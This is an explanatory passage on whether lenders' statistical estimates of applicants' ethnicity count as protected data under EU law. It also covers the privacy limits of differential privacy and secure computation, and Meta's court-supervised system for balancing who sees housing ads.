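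The GDPR's ban on processing ethnic data probably also covers a European lender's estimates of ethnicity from surnames and addresses. In August 2022, in case C-184/20, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that data revealing a sensitive trait indirectly, through comparison or deduction, fall under the GDPR's special protection. In that case, Lithuania required the heads of organisations that received public money to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published the declarations online. The declarations named the person's spouse or partner, so readers could often deduce the person's sexual orientation.

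Taken literally, the ruling could cover any list of customer names, because many surnames suggest an ethnicity. Lawyers disagree about whether the ruling applies when nobody intends to draw that inference. It applies much more clearly to an auxiliary model that estimates ethnicity, because the lender draws the inference deliberately.

The lender can't easily avoid the protection for sensitive data by arguing that its estimate is uncertain. In a 2023 case between Meta and Germany's competition authority, the Court held that this protection applies whether or not the information revealed is correct. In 2024, it held that an online order for medicine counts as health data even if the medicine is only probably for the customer. A stored 60 percent probability that someone is Roma therefore very likely counts as ethnic data. Recording the national average for everyone probably wouldn't count,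 but it would be useless for correcting decisions. The Court hasn't said how informative an estimate must be to count.

The lender therefore needs an exception, such as the AI Act's Article 4a. It also needs to satisfy Article 22 of the GDPR, which allows fully automated decisions based on special categories of data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. Both options also require safeguards for the people concerned.

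Article 4a may qualify as such a law. The lender could calculate an applicant's probability, use it once and delete it immediately, keeping only the group thresholds. This would fit the deletion condition better than keeping a permanent file would. But a regulator could still doubt that estimating every future applicant's ethnicity is "strictly necessary", especially if the lender could fix the model instead.

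An estimate of sex would not need an exception. But EU law separately prohibits service providers from treating people less favourably because of their sex, so a lender would still have to defend using different thresholds for probable men and probable women.

### Privacy for and against

Estimates have privacy advantages. Nobody has to tell a lender their race, and there is no file of recorded answers for hackers to steal. For an audit, rough estimates may be accurate enough, and the auditor can keep only the totals.

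These advantages are much smaller when a lender uses estimates to adjust decisions, because it needs a separate estimate for each applicant. More accurate estimates generally make the correction work better, so the most useful auxiliary model may also be the one applicants would find most intrusive.

People whose race is estimated without their knowledge have no chance to refuse, as they would if they were asked. A similar case arose in Austria, where from 2017 the postal service used an algorithm to estimate which political parties people were likely to favour, so that it could sell addresses for targeted advertising. One man, who had never consented, was upset to learn that it had linked him to a party he didn't support. He sued, even though the company had not passed on his estimate. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that breaking the GDPR doesn't automatically entitle someone to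 compensation, but that the harm doesn't have to reach a minimum level of seriousness to be compensated.

A wrong estimate can also lead a lender to deny someone a loan, as can happen to members of b whose applications resemble those of members of a. They are unlikely to find out why, since the estimate may not appear in the lender's records. A right to correct the record would help only partly. An applicant can correct a recorded race, but a 60 percent probability may be accurate for people who gave the same answers on the form, whatever the applicant's own race.

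Companies can also reuse an estimate for other purposes, even to exclude the people it was meant to help. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica showed that Facebook let advertisers hide housing ads from people with certain "ethnic affinities", which Facebook had inferred from their activity. Colorado's privacy rules generally require consent for inferences about sensitive traits. A company can skip consent only if it deletes the inference within 24 hours, uses it for nothing else and meets other conditions. Most banks are exempt from these rules.

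### What technical safeguards protect

Differential privacy limits how much anyone can learn about a person from the fact that their record is in a dataset. The usual method is to add random noise to published results. For any possible result,

P(result with the person's record) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it)

and the same must hold with the two sides swapped. A smaller ε gives stronger protection. At ε = 0.1, including someone's record changes the probability of any result by at most about 10.5 percent.

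Suppose a lender wants to publish how many members of group b it accepted. At ε = 0.1, the standard method adds noise with a standard deviation of about 14 people. This changes the acceptance rate by about 0.14 percentage points if b has 10,000 members, but by about 14 points if b has 100, so the noise can hide the disparities of the smallest groups. Publishing repeatedly also weakens the protection. Ten such results have a combined ε of up to 1, which allows a factor of 2.7 instead of 1.1.

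Differential privacy protects the records used to build BISG's tables, but it doesn't stop a lender from using those tables to infer someone's race from patterns among other people. BISG would give the Williams in Birmingham about the same probability of being Black even if that person had never answered the census.

Secure computation lets organisations calculate a result together without showing one another their data. Suppose an applicant belongs to b, which the system records as 1. The applicant's phone splits this into two random-looking numbers, such as 613 and 388, and sends one to the lender and the other to a civil rights group. The numbers add up to 1,001, and the system discards the thousand, leaving 1. For someone in a, they would add up to 1,000, leaving 0. Neither number alone reveals the applicant's group. But if each organisation adds up its numbers for the accepted applicants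 and they combine the two sums, they learn how many members of b the lender accepted. Niki Kilbertus and co-authors showed in 2018 that similar methods can also train a fair model and check it.

The result can still reveal the inputs. If the lender asks for totals over two sets of applicants that differ by one person, it learns that person's group. Adding differential privacy to the totals would prevent this.

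Individual decisions are harder to protect. At exact parity in the four-type example, the threshold is 5/6 minus two-thirds of the probability of belonging to b. An employee who sees a threshold of 0.433 can work out that the probability is 0.6, even if a secure system calculated it. An employee who sees only that the lender accepted someone with a 45 percent chance of repaying can work out that the person's probability of belonging to b is at least 57.5 percent.

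### Meta's housing ads

The best-documented system that acts on estimated race is Meta's, which helps determine who sees housing ads on Facebook, Instagram and Messenger. Meta shows ads to the users it expects to respond, and researchers had found that this skewed who saw housing ads by race and sex, even when the advertiser targeted a balanced audience. In June 2022, the US government sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act and settled the case at the same time.

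Meta denied wrongdoing but paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum. It also agreed to stop using a tool for housing ads that found users similar to an advertiser's existing customers. Under the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), it had to build a Variance Reduction System (VRS), which makes the people who see an ad more like the people who could have seen it.

The system compares two audiences. The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen any ad on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days, with each person weighted in proportion to the number of ads they saw. The actual audience is the eligible people who saw the housing ad. Meta takes users' sex from their profiles and estimates their race with a version of BISG that has added privacy protections.

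For example, 60 percent of the eligible audience's ad views might come from White users, 20 percent from Black users, 15 percent from Hispanic users and 5 percent from Asian users. If the corresponding shares for the housing ad are 75, 10, 10 and 5 percent, the variance is 15 percent, because that share of the housing ad's views would have to move from White users to Black and Hispanic users for the two audiences to match.

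Once enough people have seen the ad, the system regularly measures the variance and adjusts how the ad ranks against others for later users. Meta proposed to use sex and estimated race only in totals, with protections against identifying individuals. But the mix of viewers can change only if the adjustments favour users who are more likely to belong to the underrepresented group. The system therefore steers ads by group, even if nobody at Meta can look up a user's estimated race.

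In January 2023, Meta and the Justice Department agreed on targets for the end of that year. The variance had to be at most 10 percent for 91.7 percent of covered housing ads when measured by sex, and for 81 percent when measured by estimated race. An outside reviewer, Guidehouse, checked Meta's compliance every four months. It had issued five reports by the end of 2024, according to the Justice Department's summary of the case. Meta also said it would extend the approach to job and credit ads, RTTNews reported.

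In tests with real ads, the system reduced variance but raised advertisers' costs. The targets also have weaknesses. They are based on views instead of people, so showing an ad once to each of 5,000 men and ten times to each of 500 women would count as balanced. Meta could meet them by showing an ad to fewer people in the overrepresented group, without showing it to anyone new. It could also apply the system only to small advertisers.

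Another problem with the target for race is that it is based on estimated race. Meta's delivery system uses people's behaviour, which BISG does not use. Suppose BISG gives everyone with a certain surname in a certain neighbourhood a 50 percent probability of being Black. Meta could show the ad only to the White people among them, and the measured variance would be zero.

When the parties agreed on the targets, the Justice Department announced that court oversight would last through June 27, 2026. After that date, the settlement no longer required Meta to meet the targets, submit to outside reviews or keep the system. It is not publicly clear whether Meta still uses the system in the same form. The government's promise not to sue over the same practices also expired, but the Justice Department has since joined the federal retreat from disparate impact. A new challenge to Meta's housing ads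 is therefore more likely to come from a state or a private group than from the department.
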